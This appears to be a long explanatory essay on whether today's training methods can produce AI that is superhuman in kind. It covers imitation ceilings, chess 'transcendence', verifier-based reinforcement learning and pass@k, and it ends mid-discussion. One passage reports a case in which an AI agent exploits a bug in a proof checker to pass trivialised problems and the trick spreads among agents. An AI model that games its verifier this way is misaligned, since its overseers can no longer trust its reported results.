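# Can Current AI Training Produce Intelligence Qualitatively Beyond Human Level, and Would Existing Tests Show It?

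## What "qualitatively superhuman" means and how today's models are trained

Large language models are programs that learn to produce text, code and mathematical argument from very large collections of mostly human writing. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind improve them mainly by using more computation and data and by adding further stages of practice. Some researchers hold that these methods can make AI faster, better read and far more numerous than people, but never better in kind, because people could do anything such a system did if they had enough time. Others hold that the same methods can produce abilities beyond human reach, and that some may already exist but go undetected because no current test measures them. Which side is right depends on what "better in kind" means and on what the training does.

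### Speed, numbers and quality

The usual terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three forms of greater-than-human intelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. For example, it might read a month's worth of legal case files in a morning and write the same memo that a good lawyer would have written at the end of the month. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it does best on tasks that split into parts, as when a large company designs an airliner. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice. Bostrom compares this to the difference between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee could not do algebra even with more time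 or the help of a thousand others.

The same summary also gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes.

Of the ways AI might surpass humans, only quality is in dispute. Greater speed and numbers follow from running software on more and faster computers. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that today's language models take in several books in seconds, and that anyone with the hardware can copy a program together with everything it has learned. Better hardware doesn't so obviously lead to higher-quality intelligence, and *Superintelligence 5* remarks that it isn't even clear what multiplying quality by ten would mean.

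The definition in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry by Pablo and Leo in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, also requires the system to be at least as fast as a typical human mind. That condition seems unnecessary, because a machine that took a year to reach a result that no number of people could ever reach would still be doing something people can't.

Bostrom thought, however, that each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same even though their "direct reach" differs. An AI that was merely fast might invent a successor that was better in kind. If so, the dispute about present methods is about direct reach, meaning what systems produced by today's training can do themselves, before they invent any successors.

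### DeepMind's bar, and why mere numbers could clear it

Genewein and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They define artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every domain people care about. The Go program AlphaGo and the protein-structure program AlphaFold are not ASI, since each is superhuman in a single domain.

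One way to make ASI concrete is to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. An ASI would reliably do better than this group, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts have only the technology and textbooks of 2010, because with later technology they might build an ASI and give it the problem.

A system could clear this very high bar without differing from us in kind. Ten years of work by 20,000 experts comes to 200,000 person-years. Suppose a developer has an AI exactly as good as a human expert, so that it never has a thought an expert could not have had. If the developer ran 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, one in each expert's place, they would finish the work in a year. At fifteen times human speed, they would have months left in that year to check and improve the result.

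One objection is that faster thinking would not make laboratory experiments run ten times faster. Another is that 20,000 copies of one model may lack the variety of 20,000 different people, and Genewein and colleagues treat how much a uniform group gains from working together as an open question. For problems that need only thinking, though, the argument from speed and numbers is hard to reject. Genewein and colleagues come close to making it themselves when they say it seems hard to deny that millions or billions of very fast human-level systems would amount to ASI, even if none of them individually exceeded human level.

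The supply of copies is not far-fetched either. They estimate that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, better hardware contributes a factor of 1.5, larger investment 2.5 and better algorithms 3, for a product of 11.25, which they round down to ten. Ten years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion, so for every copy running today there could be more copies than there are people alive. They do not promise that the trend will last that long.

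Conversely, a narrow system that made one kind of discovery no group of people could make would be qualitatively superhuman, but it would not be ASI because it would lack breadth.

Behind these definitions stands a formal measure, the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is a task, V(π, μ) is the agent's expected reward on that task, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the task, so simpler tasks count for more. Genewein and colleagues use the score to ground their informal terms and do not try to compute it. The score places intelligence on a single scale, up to a theoretical maximum that no real computer can attain, but it does not define a point on that scale where a difference in degree becomes a difference in kind.

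A plainer and more useful test for that is whether people could have reached the result with more time, more people or better notes. If they could not have, the AI was qualitatively superhuman. Otherwise, its advantage was speed, numbers or memory.

Genewein and colleagues mention two feats that show how the test works. In one, an AI translated Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In the other, an AI found and confirmed nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted repairs for them. Both are astonishing amounts of work, but neither is evidence of a difference in kind, because enough programmers and security researchers could do the same work given enough months.

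The people in the test have to work without the AI, for the same reason that DeepMind's experts are limited to 2010. The test also has to concern what people can do in practice, because in principle a patient person could carry out any computer's steps with pencil and paper. Some conclude from this that no difference in kind is possible. Nobody can run the test properly, because no one is going to give an open problem to 20,000 experts for ten years, and very few problems have ever had that much attention. We have to judge from what people managed with the effort they did make, which leaves room for argument in the cases that matter.

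### How developers train a model

Training begins with pretraining. Developers start with a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a huge number of adjustable values called parameters. Almost all language models use a type of neural network called a transformer. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, according to *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 article in the AI news publication Transformer. Developers run the network over an enormous body of text, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next.

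The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the log loss, the model's average surprise at the text:

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gave it based on the tokens before it, and T is the number of tokens. In the sentence "The capital of France is Paris," a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. A model that gave each of 100,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of 11.5 at every position. To reduce the average loss across the whole internet, a network has to learn spelling and grammar, then facts, and then much of the reasoning that makes the next line of an argument predictable.

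Pretraining produces a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. If a prompt contains a question, the model may continue with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper.

Pretraining performance follows approximate power laws in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of computation, so each further step of improvement takes a multiple of the resources of the one before. The three have to grow together. Genewein and colleagues cite Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that beat larger ones trained on too little data for their size. They also cite an estimate that high-quality human text will run out later this decade.

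The next stage is fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on selected examples. Developers show the base model instructions paired with good responses. They also have people rate the model's answers, and they reward the answers those people like. This turns a model that continues text into an assistant. According to Transformer, fine-tuning mostly gets the model to express its stored knowledge in an agreeable form.

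In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model gets a problem with a definite right answer, such as a piece of code to write or a theorem to prove, and makes a number of attempts. A verifier then accepts or rejects each one. The verifier can be a program that runs the code against a set of tests, a checker that goes through a proof line by line, or the rules of a game. Training then makes the steps that led to accepted answers more probable and the steps that led to rejected ones less so. Much of the argument about going beyond human level concerns this stage because no person has to have written the solution beforehand. According to Transformer, this stage is responsible for much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, though most of what models know still comes from pretraining. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year, the later stages of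 training, which often consist of artificial practice tasks of this kind, have begun to match and overtake general pretraining in the computation they use.

All of this depends on the verifier, because a flawed one will keep accepting non-solutions. In one case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, researchers asked a group of AI agents to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it rewrite a problem as a trivial one. The trick spread quickly through the group, though some of the other agents reported it and organized a boycott.

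After training, developers freeze the parameters, so the model does not learn lastingly from its conversations with customers. Its performance can still depend on test-time compute, the amount of computation used to produce an answer. The model may write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, make many attempts and keep the best, or search through possible approaches. Developers can then train the next model on the improved answers. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play through a similar loop. It used search to find better moves than it would otherwise have picked, learned to pick those moves without searching, and then searched again with its improved judgment.

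The last additions are outside the network. Developers connect the model to tools, such as a web search, a store of documents or a computer on which it can run code, and let it act over many steps toward a goal. People call a model used this way an agent. Developers also run agents in teams that resemble human organizations, with one agent planning, others working and others reviewing. The division of labor is often superficial, because the members are usually copies of one general model with different instructions. Genewein and colleagues think that much of the gain so far comes from working in parallel and little from real specialization.

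Researchers measure what this training has achieved with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. The same problems can serve as a benchmark or a verifier, but a verifier's results go back into training, while a benchmark's scores are supposed to stay out of it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best models score so near the top that the test no longer tells them apart. Language models largely drafted this report, which comes from the research organization RAND, and staff then checked it.

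### Who thinks these methods are enough

There is little disagreement about pretraining alone. Genewein and colleagues write that continuing to scale it up is not sufficient for AGI or ASI, and they add that many others have said so. But no leading developer relies on pretraining alone any more, so this is a smaller concession than it might appear.

They also see a fairly broad consensus that the current approach falls short of human-level AGI, even with fine-tuning, test-time compute and tools added. Among other things, it lacks a way to keep learning after training and reliable decision-making in environments that respond to the agent's actions. Yet they count work on these gaps as evolution of the current approach, which they think may develop fairly smoothly into AGI as developers add more components. Much of the disagreement in this field is about how much developers can add before the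 approach no longer counts as the current one.

The best-known poll on the question predates most of this. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed its community for a report it published in March 2025. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76 percent thought scaling was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Live Science describes the question as being about large language models, but the survey's phrase was "current AI approaches", which is broader.

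The figure deserves some caution. AAAI (2025) reports that 67 percent of its 475 respondents worked mainly in academia, only 19 percent were in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55 percent answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and embodiment, so any one percentage can be based on far fewer than 475 people. Among those who answered on reasoning, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning built on explicit rules and logic, as in older AI. By 2026, Genewein and colleagues could list a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of mathematical manuscripts among the products of AI runs. One could defend the 2025 majority by arguing that many of those manuscripts went through a proof checker, which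 is itself a symbolic technique, but that is still not the half-and-half mixture most respondents seem to have had in mind.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) is a newer survey on a different question. It covers a wave of questions from April and May 2026 and defines AGI as a commercial system that beats the professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expected year is 2050, with a one-in-four chance of its coming by 2039. Superforecasters, people with a strong record on earlier predictions, said 2047. These dates don't show whether a forecaster expects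 present methods to get there slowly or expects them to fail and something else to succeed.

Such forecasts also become outdated quickly. The same survey asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Eighteen days after the survey opened, the testing organization METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, roughly double the record of 1.5 hours when the survey began.

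More information does not seem to make the experts agree. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organizations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, even after settling on a definition.

The individual doubters also disagree about what is missing. Transformer reports that Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, says scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. His new company is working on systems that learn an abstract model of the world from sights and sounds and use it to predict the effects of actions. David Silver, who led the reinforcement learning program at DeepMind, thinks the problem is training on human data, and has raised over a billion dollars to build systems that learn from their own experience without imitating people. Yuan Cao, another former DeepMind scientist, compares a language model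 to a net whose mesh gets finer with more data but always has holes. He thinks a model with fixed parameters can recombine what it has stored but cannot come up with a truly new idea, and he wants to join it to a symbolic system whose concepts can change. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says only that the age of scaling is over and it is time for research again, "just with big computers."

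On the other side, the heads of the large AI companies have long sounded confident. Fortune (2025) quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI saying that systems pointing toward AGI were "coming into view" and Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that AGI might arrive as early as 2026. It noted that many researchers considered such talk marketing, and both men were raising a great deal of money at the time. People with a less immediate financial interest have made similar claims. *Position* (2026), a paper that favors systems of many agents over one ever-larger model, cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the language models of the day had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, takes a middle position. In an interview quoted by Transformer, he says that existing techniques might scale all the way to AGI with some innovation, and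 he puts the chance that one or two big ideas are still missing at roughly 50 percent.

Nearly all of this concerns human-level ability, which is a separate question from whether AI can exceed people in kind. A system could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition in every occupation and never do anything that a good professional with more time could not. A system could also be much worse than people at some ordinary skill and permanently better at another. The person who wrote Transformer's article qualified for a driving test in Florida after 50 supervised hours, while Waymo's self-driving software still makes inexplicable mistakes after more than 200 million miles. That is a serious shortcoming, but it has no obvious bearing on whether some other model could find a theorem that no group of mathematicians would ever have found.

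Even if LeCun is right about human-level AI, whether AI could be better than people in kind would remain an open question. Cao's doubt does bear on that question, as does what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. They allow that this barrier might keep each model at about human level while large collectives of models far exceeded that level. In that case, ASI as they define it would exist without any machine being better than people in kind.

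## Whether a model trained to imitate people can surpass them

Pretraining teaches a model to predict text that people wrote. The blog post *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* sets out to refute what it describes as a common argument, that the smartest of those writers will tend to be a ceiling on how smart the model can get. But an exact version of the argument is correct as far as it goes, and it puts the ceiling even lower, at the average writer.

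### The ceiling argument

Let p be the probabilities with which people continue a text, and q the probabilities that the model assigns. The expected log loss is then the sum of two terms:

expected loss = H(p) + D(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the human text, the surprise that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because people don't always write the same thing in the same situation. D(p ‖ q) is the divergence, the extra surprise caused by the model's probabilities differing from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Training cannot change how people wrote, so it can only shrink the divergence, and the best possible model copies the human distribution exactly, including its errors.

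Suppose 60 percent of the people who answer a question online get it right and the other 40 percent all give the same wrong answer. A model that assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two answers has an expected loss of 0.67, the lowest possible. A better-informed model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.99 would have a loss of 1.85, and further training would push it back toward the human error rate.

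*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, a model trained to imitate a group of experts will do no better on any given test than the best expert on that test. The proof assumes that the model has unlimited data and can represent any function. Such a model minimizes its loss by averaging the experts' probabilities, so its expected score on a test is the average of theirs, which cannot exceed the highest. The proof also assumes that each expert is equally likely to have written any given example and that the model's output follows the learned probabilities exactly. Neither of these two assumptions has to be true in practice.

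### Predicting can be harder than writing

One reply accepts the mathematics but denies that it limits ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "1,022,117 = 1009 × 1013" only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor 1,022,117 to predict the rest. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists themselves may have been unable to do. A model that predicts human mistakes also need not be as error-prone as the people who make them, just as an actress need not be as error-prone as a person whose errors she can guess and play on stage.

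Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025), in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, illustrate the point with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars for years without discovering the law behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry would do better the more it understood about how planets move.

This is compatible with the theorem. Brahe found the position of Mars by looking rather than calculating, so the "expert" the model imitates is Brahe together with the sky. A model that matched his entries without observing the sky would be no better than that expert, but it would be doing something Brahe could not do. The ceiling argument therefore limits what a perfect model writes, but not what it has to work out to write it.

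This argument doesn't settle how capable real models will become. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't factor products of large primes. He also calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the prediction task is harder than being a human, and several commenters objected. The difficulty depends on the score required, since predicting text passably is easy but no one can predict it perfectly. According to one commenter, Yudkowsky retreated to the milder claim that being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. That claim is true, but the same is true of playing chess or computing digits of pi. It implies that training keeps pushing a model to improve past the human level, but not that a network of affordable size will do so. Yudkowsky and Soares concede this when they call the adequacy of modern architectures, training and data a separate question, and they mention studies in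 which language models trained on orbits failed to apply Newton's mechanics. Even a model that found the shape of the orbits in Brahe's data would have surpassed only Brahe, not people in general, because Kepler found it within about a decade.

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), gives some evidence of how much prediction has improved in practice. It reports the log loss of the company's base models on text kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), describes the data as 13 models measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. Yang Liang's report for the Chinese news site DoNews (2026) puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the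 models that began solving long-open mathematical problems. That drop means the typical probability of the correct next token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

Pachocki regards such progress as the main way that surprising new abilities emerge, in a passage quoted by Davidmanheim (2026) in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. The same data also give a reason to doubt this. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. The sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement. Still, the recent fall in prediction error makes it unlikely that the error had already reached its minimum. That minimum is unknown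 because nobody knows the entropy of the text.

A blog post called *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* objects that lowering loss is the wrong goal. A model trained on every recorded chess game learns to play both well and badly, and to choose openings that were popular in the 1960s when a game looks like it's from that decade. The records fill several gigabytes, while the leading chess program Stockfish fits in three or four megabytes, so most of what the model learns has nothing to do with winning. It may not play its best unless someone tells it to play as Magnus Carlsen. However, chess also provides the best-known case of an imitator that plays better than the people it learned from.

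### How a model can outplay its teachers

The effect depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how closely the model's output follows the probabilities it learned. At temperature 1, the model picks each continuation with its learned probability. At lower temperatures it picks the more likely ones more often, and near zero it always picks the most likely one. The usual formula raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

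Suppose that in every position the experts find the best move 60 percent of the time and choose each of four bad moves 10 percent of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator also finds the best move 60 percent of the time. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling them, so 0.6 becomes 0.36, each 0.1 becomes 0.01, and the best move gets 0.36 out of 0.40, or 90 percent. Near temperature zero, the model plays the best move almost every time. Its choices then match a majority vote of the experts, so it plays better than any of them using only what it learned from their moves.

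To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion chess games played on the website Lichess in 2023 to train small, 50-million-parameter transformers to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players rated up to 1300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1500. They gave the models no rules, no view of the board and no reward for winning. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of strength, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

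At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. That is well above the players they imitated, but it is only the rating that Lichess gives a newcomer. The gain came mostly from a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, Stockfish's estimates show that lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and each blunders in a different place.

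The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that a 1500-rated player is not a noisy 2000-rated one. In support, they found that moves varied less in the dataset with the higher cutoff, though they could measure this only in positions that came up more than a hundred times, which leaves out most of the middle game. The two successful models also stopped at about the same rating, which fits the idea that a vote removes weak players' accidental mistakes but keeps those that come from not understanding the game.

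### When everyone makes the same mistake

Real people often make the same mistakes, and then choosing the most likely move can lower accuracy. Suppose the players still find the best move 60 percent of the time overall, but half of the positions are easy and half contain a trap. In the easy positions, 90 percent of the players find the best move. In the traps, 30 percent find it, 50 percent make the same tempting blunder, and the rest play something else. A model at temperature 1 is right 60 percent of the time, just like the players. Near temperature zero, it picks the players' most common move, which is right in every easy position and wrong in every trap, so its overall accuracy falls to 50 percent, below that of the players it imitates.

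This problem has been observed in votes among language models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 had the right answer for 98.4 percent of the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

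Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three open models answer 150 competition-mathematics questions, with 16 responses to each. When the majority was wrong, often none of the responses was correct, so there was no right answer to pick. More reasoning by the same model rarely changed the chosen answer, but running programs corrected more errors than it introduced at every level of agreement the researchers tried.

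### Specialists and combinations

An imitator can also beat the people it imitates without any change of temperature, because people write more about what they know. Suppose a doctor is right on 90 percent of medical questions and 50 percent of legal ones, and a lawyer has the opposite record. If each writes nine tenths of the text in their own field, a perfect imitator is right on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 86 percent, of the questions in each field. The doctor and the lawyer each average 70 percent across the two fields. The imitator does better here because the example drops the theorem's assumption that every expert writes about every topic equally often.

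Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this skill selection in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, and they call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. They tested both using facts about invented people and places, so that no model could have been trained on them before. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on paragraphs that simulated experts wrote about these facts. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20 percent of the facts and erred independently, the model answered more than 80 percent of the questions correctly. When the experts were specialists who each knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts, the model's answers were close to perfect, provided there were enough specialists and they wrote mostly about what they knew.

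The hardest case was skill generalization, where no single expert knows the answer. For example, one expert might know which firm employs a certain woman and another where the firm has its headquarters, and the question is where her employer is based. A one-billion-parameter Llama model answered 34 percent of such questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for a shortcut based on how often words occur together. More varied phrasing of the facts raised the model's score to 37 percent. When the model wrote out the intermediate step, it scored more than 60 percent.

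None of this is qualitatively beyond people. A reader with both experts' notes could answer the question about the headquarters in seconds. A chatbot that knows cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well outdoes any individual, as Abreu and colleagues say, but a cryptographer, a lawyer and a literary scholar could together match it.

### A rule missing from the data

A more basic doubt is whether a transformer can do more than interpolate, or handle new cases by their resemblance to cases it has seen. Cao's picture of a net with an ever finer mesh is one version of this doubt. The question is nearly impossible to settle for a model trained on a body of text the size of the internet, because that text may contain something similar to any given answer.

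Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, therefore built a tiny world in which interpolation must fail. It is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes step by step. A cell's next value is 1 if an odd number of the three cells consisting of itself and its two neighbors are 1, and 0 otherwise. There are eight possible patterns of three cells, and Gray removed one of them from everything he scored the model on. If he removed 111, for example, the correct result would be 1, but the most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. A method that relies on similarity will then answer 0, and Gray proves that several standard methods must do so.

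The model could learn the missing answer only indirectly. It had to predict four steps in a row, so a wrong value at a hidden position caused errors in later predictions at positions that did count. In 50 passes through the data, small transformers learned the missing value in 8 of 80 runs. With 220 passes, on patterns they had failed to learn at first, they succeeded in 47 of 60 runs. With a rule that used five cells instead of three and had 8 of its 32 patterns hidden, all ten runs succeeded. Gray examined the internals of two models that had learned the three-cell rule and found that they computed it exactly.

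Gray claims only an existence proof. It refutes the view that transformers cannot in principle learn a rule they have not seen, but it does not establish when this happens in large language models. The network worked out something nobody had shown it, but people could have done so too, because the data completely determined the missing value and a conventional equation solver could recover it from two time steps.

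The training method is another reason for caution. All ten runs on the five-cell rule failed when the model predicted only one step at a time. Ordinary pretraining also scores each token separately, given the real text before it. Gray did get a positive result with ordinary next-token training in a separate test, where the model had to identify pairs of operations on numbers. One of the 49 possible pairs never appeared in training, and the transformer did better on that pair than every interpolation method he tried, though its accuracy fell by roughly half when it could not write out intermediate results. It had seen both operations in other pairs, so this looks more like the kind of combination Abreu and colleagues studied than discovering something new.

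### When human text runs out

All of these gains need varied human data, and the supply is limited. Genewein and colleagues list a shortage of high-quality data as a potential blocker to progress, but they think developers may get past it relatively smoothly by training on data that models generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. Whether this can work depends on what information the data contain beyond the model's own outputs.

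If developers train a new model on everything an old one writes, the formula for the log loss applies again, with p now standing for the old model. The loss is lowest when the new model is an exact copy of the old one. In practice the copy is slightly worse, because finite samples miss some rare things. A fact that the old model mentions in one document out of a million has a 37 percent chance of not appearing in a sample of a million documents. Repeating the process loses more each time, which researchers call model collapse.

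Developers can do better by generating the training data at low temperature, so that the next model learns the answers that win the vote. This works only once, because the first round removes the scattered errors along with the variety that made the vote useful. The new model then confidently gives the wrong answer wherever the vote was wrong. *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* is therefore right that this kind of synthetic data only removes noise.

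One of the post's readers replied that models can also try to solve problems and train on the solutions that worked. This differs in principle from imitation because checking the solutions adds information. In the trap positions above, the imitator finds the best move 30 percent of the time. If a reliable checker discards its other moves, a model trained on the rest will surpass its teachers in the same positions where a vote would have made it worse. DeepMind's AlphaZero used no human games and relied on the rules to determine who had won. The method requires the model to get the answer right sometimes, and Ma and Zhang's 16 responses show that it often doesn't.

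Learning from a stronger model, called distillation, can quickly bring a weak model up to its teacher's level, but the teacher must first acquire its abilities. Microsoft AI (2026) lists "learned, not inherited" as a design principle for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 and says that intelligence imitated in this way is faster to acquire but harder to steer. The company is explaining its design choice here, not reporting an experimental result.

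Imitation can therefore make a model more reliable than the people it learned from, better informed than any one of them, and able to combine facts that none of them had combined. A well-organized group with a good library and enough time could do the same. No experiment here shows imitation alone producing a skill that the writers lacked and that people could not have assembled from what they knew. Abreu and colleagues exclude the acquisition of new skills, which they call "skill discovery", from their framework, and Zhang and colleagues state that their chess results offer no evidence of solutions a human expert could not devise. The prediction objective does reward such skills wherever people have written down events they could not foresee, but no one has shown that pretraining has ever produced one.

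## Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or sharpens old ones

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses a verifier to score answers, so unlike imitation, it can reward correct answers that no person may ever have given. In board games, this was enough to pass human level by a wide margin. It is less clear whether it is enough for language models, because training can reward only answers that the model already produces, and the model learned to produce them by imitation.

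### What AlphaZero had

AlphaZero's loop of searching and learning needed only the rules of the game. For each position, its neural network gave a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who would win. Both were random at first. To choose a move, the program searched ahead, used the network to evaluate the positions it reached, and recorded which first moves led to the best results. It played whole games against itself this way. Training then adjusted the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search results and its estimates closer to how the games had ended. The improved network made the next search better, and the cycle repeated.

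AlphaGo Zero, an earlier version that played only Go, trained for three days and then won all 100 games against the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. This is a good candidate for a difference in kind, though in one narrow domain, because people had studied Go for more than two thousand years, many full time, without reaching that level.

Most intellectual work lacks the conditions that made this possible. The rules of Go determine the result of every game automatically and without error. A computer can simulate the game exactly, so the program could play millions of games without waiting for real-world results. No position has more than 361 legal moves. Because the program played against itself, its opponent was always equally strong, and it won about half its games at every skill level. A chemist, by contrast, may wait months for an ambiguous result, and even a mathematician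 with a perfect proof checker can't confirm that a proof works until it is complete.

### How the loop works for a language model

Developers start with a pretrained language model rather than from random play, because the model chooses among something like 100,000 tokens at every step, and a random string of them would essentially never be a correct proof. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often 8 or 16, and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in attempts marked above the group's average and lowers it for those marked below, by an amount that depends on the difference. This is repeated for thousands of problems, usually several times each.

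In GRPO, a widely used version of the procedure, the size of the push for attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where r stands for the marks in the group and sd for their standard deviation. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. If all eight are wrong, every mark equals the mean and every push is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out what this implies: the model learns nothing from exactly those problems that lie beyond its present ability.

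### Telling a new ability from better aim

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a hundred tries before training and every other try afterward. It may have learned something, or it may only have become better at picking a solution it already had. To find out, researchers let the untrained model try many times. The measure they use is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, then

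pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has about a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If the trained model's lead over the untrained one disappears as the number of attempts grows, training has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach. If the untrained model keeps failing on problems that the trained one solves, training seems to have added a new ability.

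In practice p is unknown. Researchers draw n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 2 correct attempts out of 10 and k = 5, it is 56/252, so pass@5 is 78 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the simpler formula would give 67 percent, and that shortcut comes out too low on average.

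The measure depends on choosing a sensible k, the number of tries the model gets. If k is large enough, even random typing would solve every problem. But a few hundred tries are too few to distinguish a solution the model would find once in a billion tries from one it would never find.

### The finding that started the dispute

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare open base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of mathematics problems, and a few other models on coding and on questions about images. The trained models were well ahead at k = 1, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics set,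 the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

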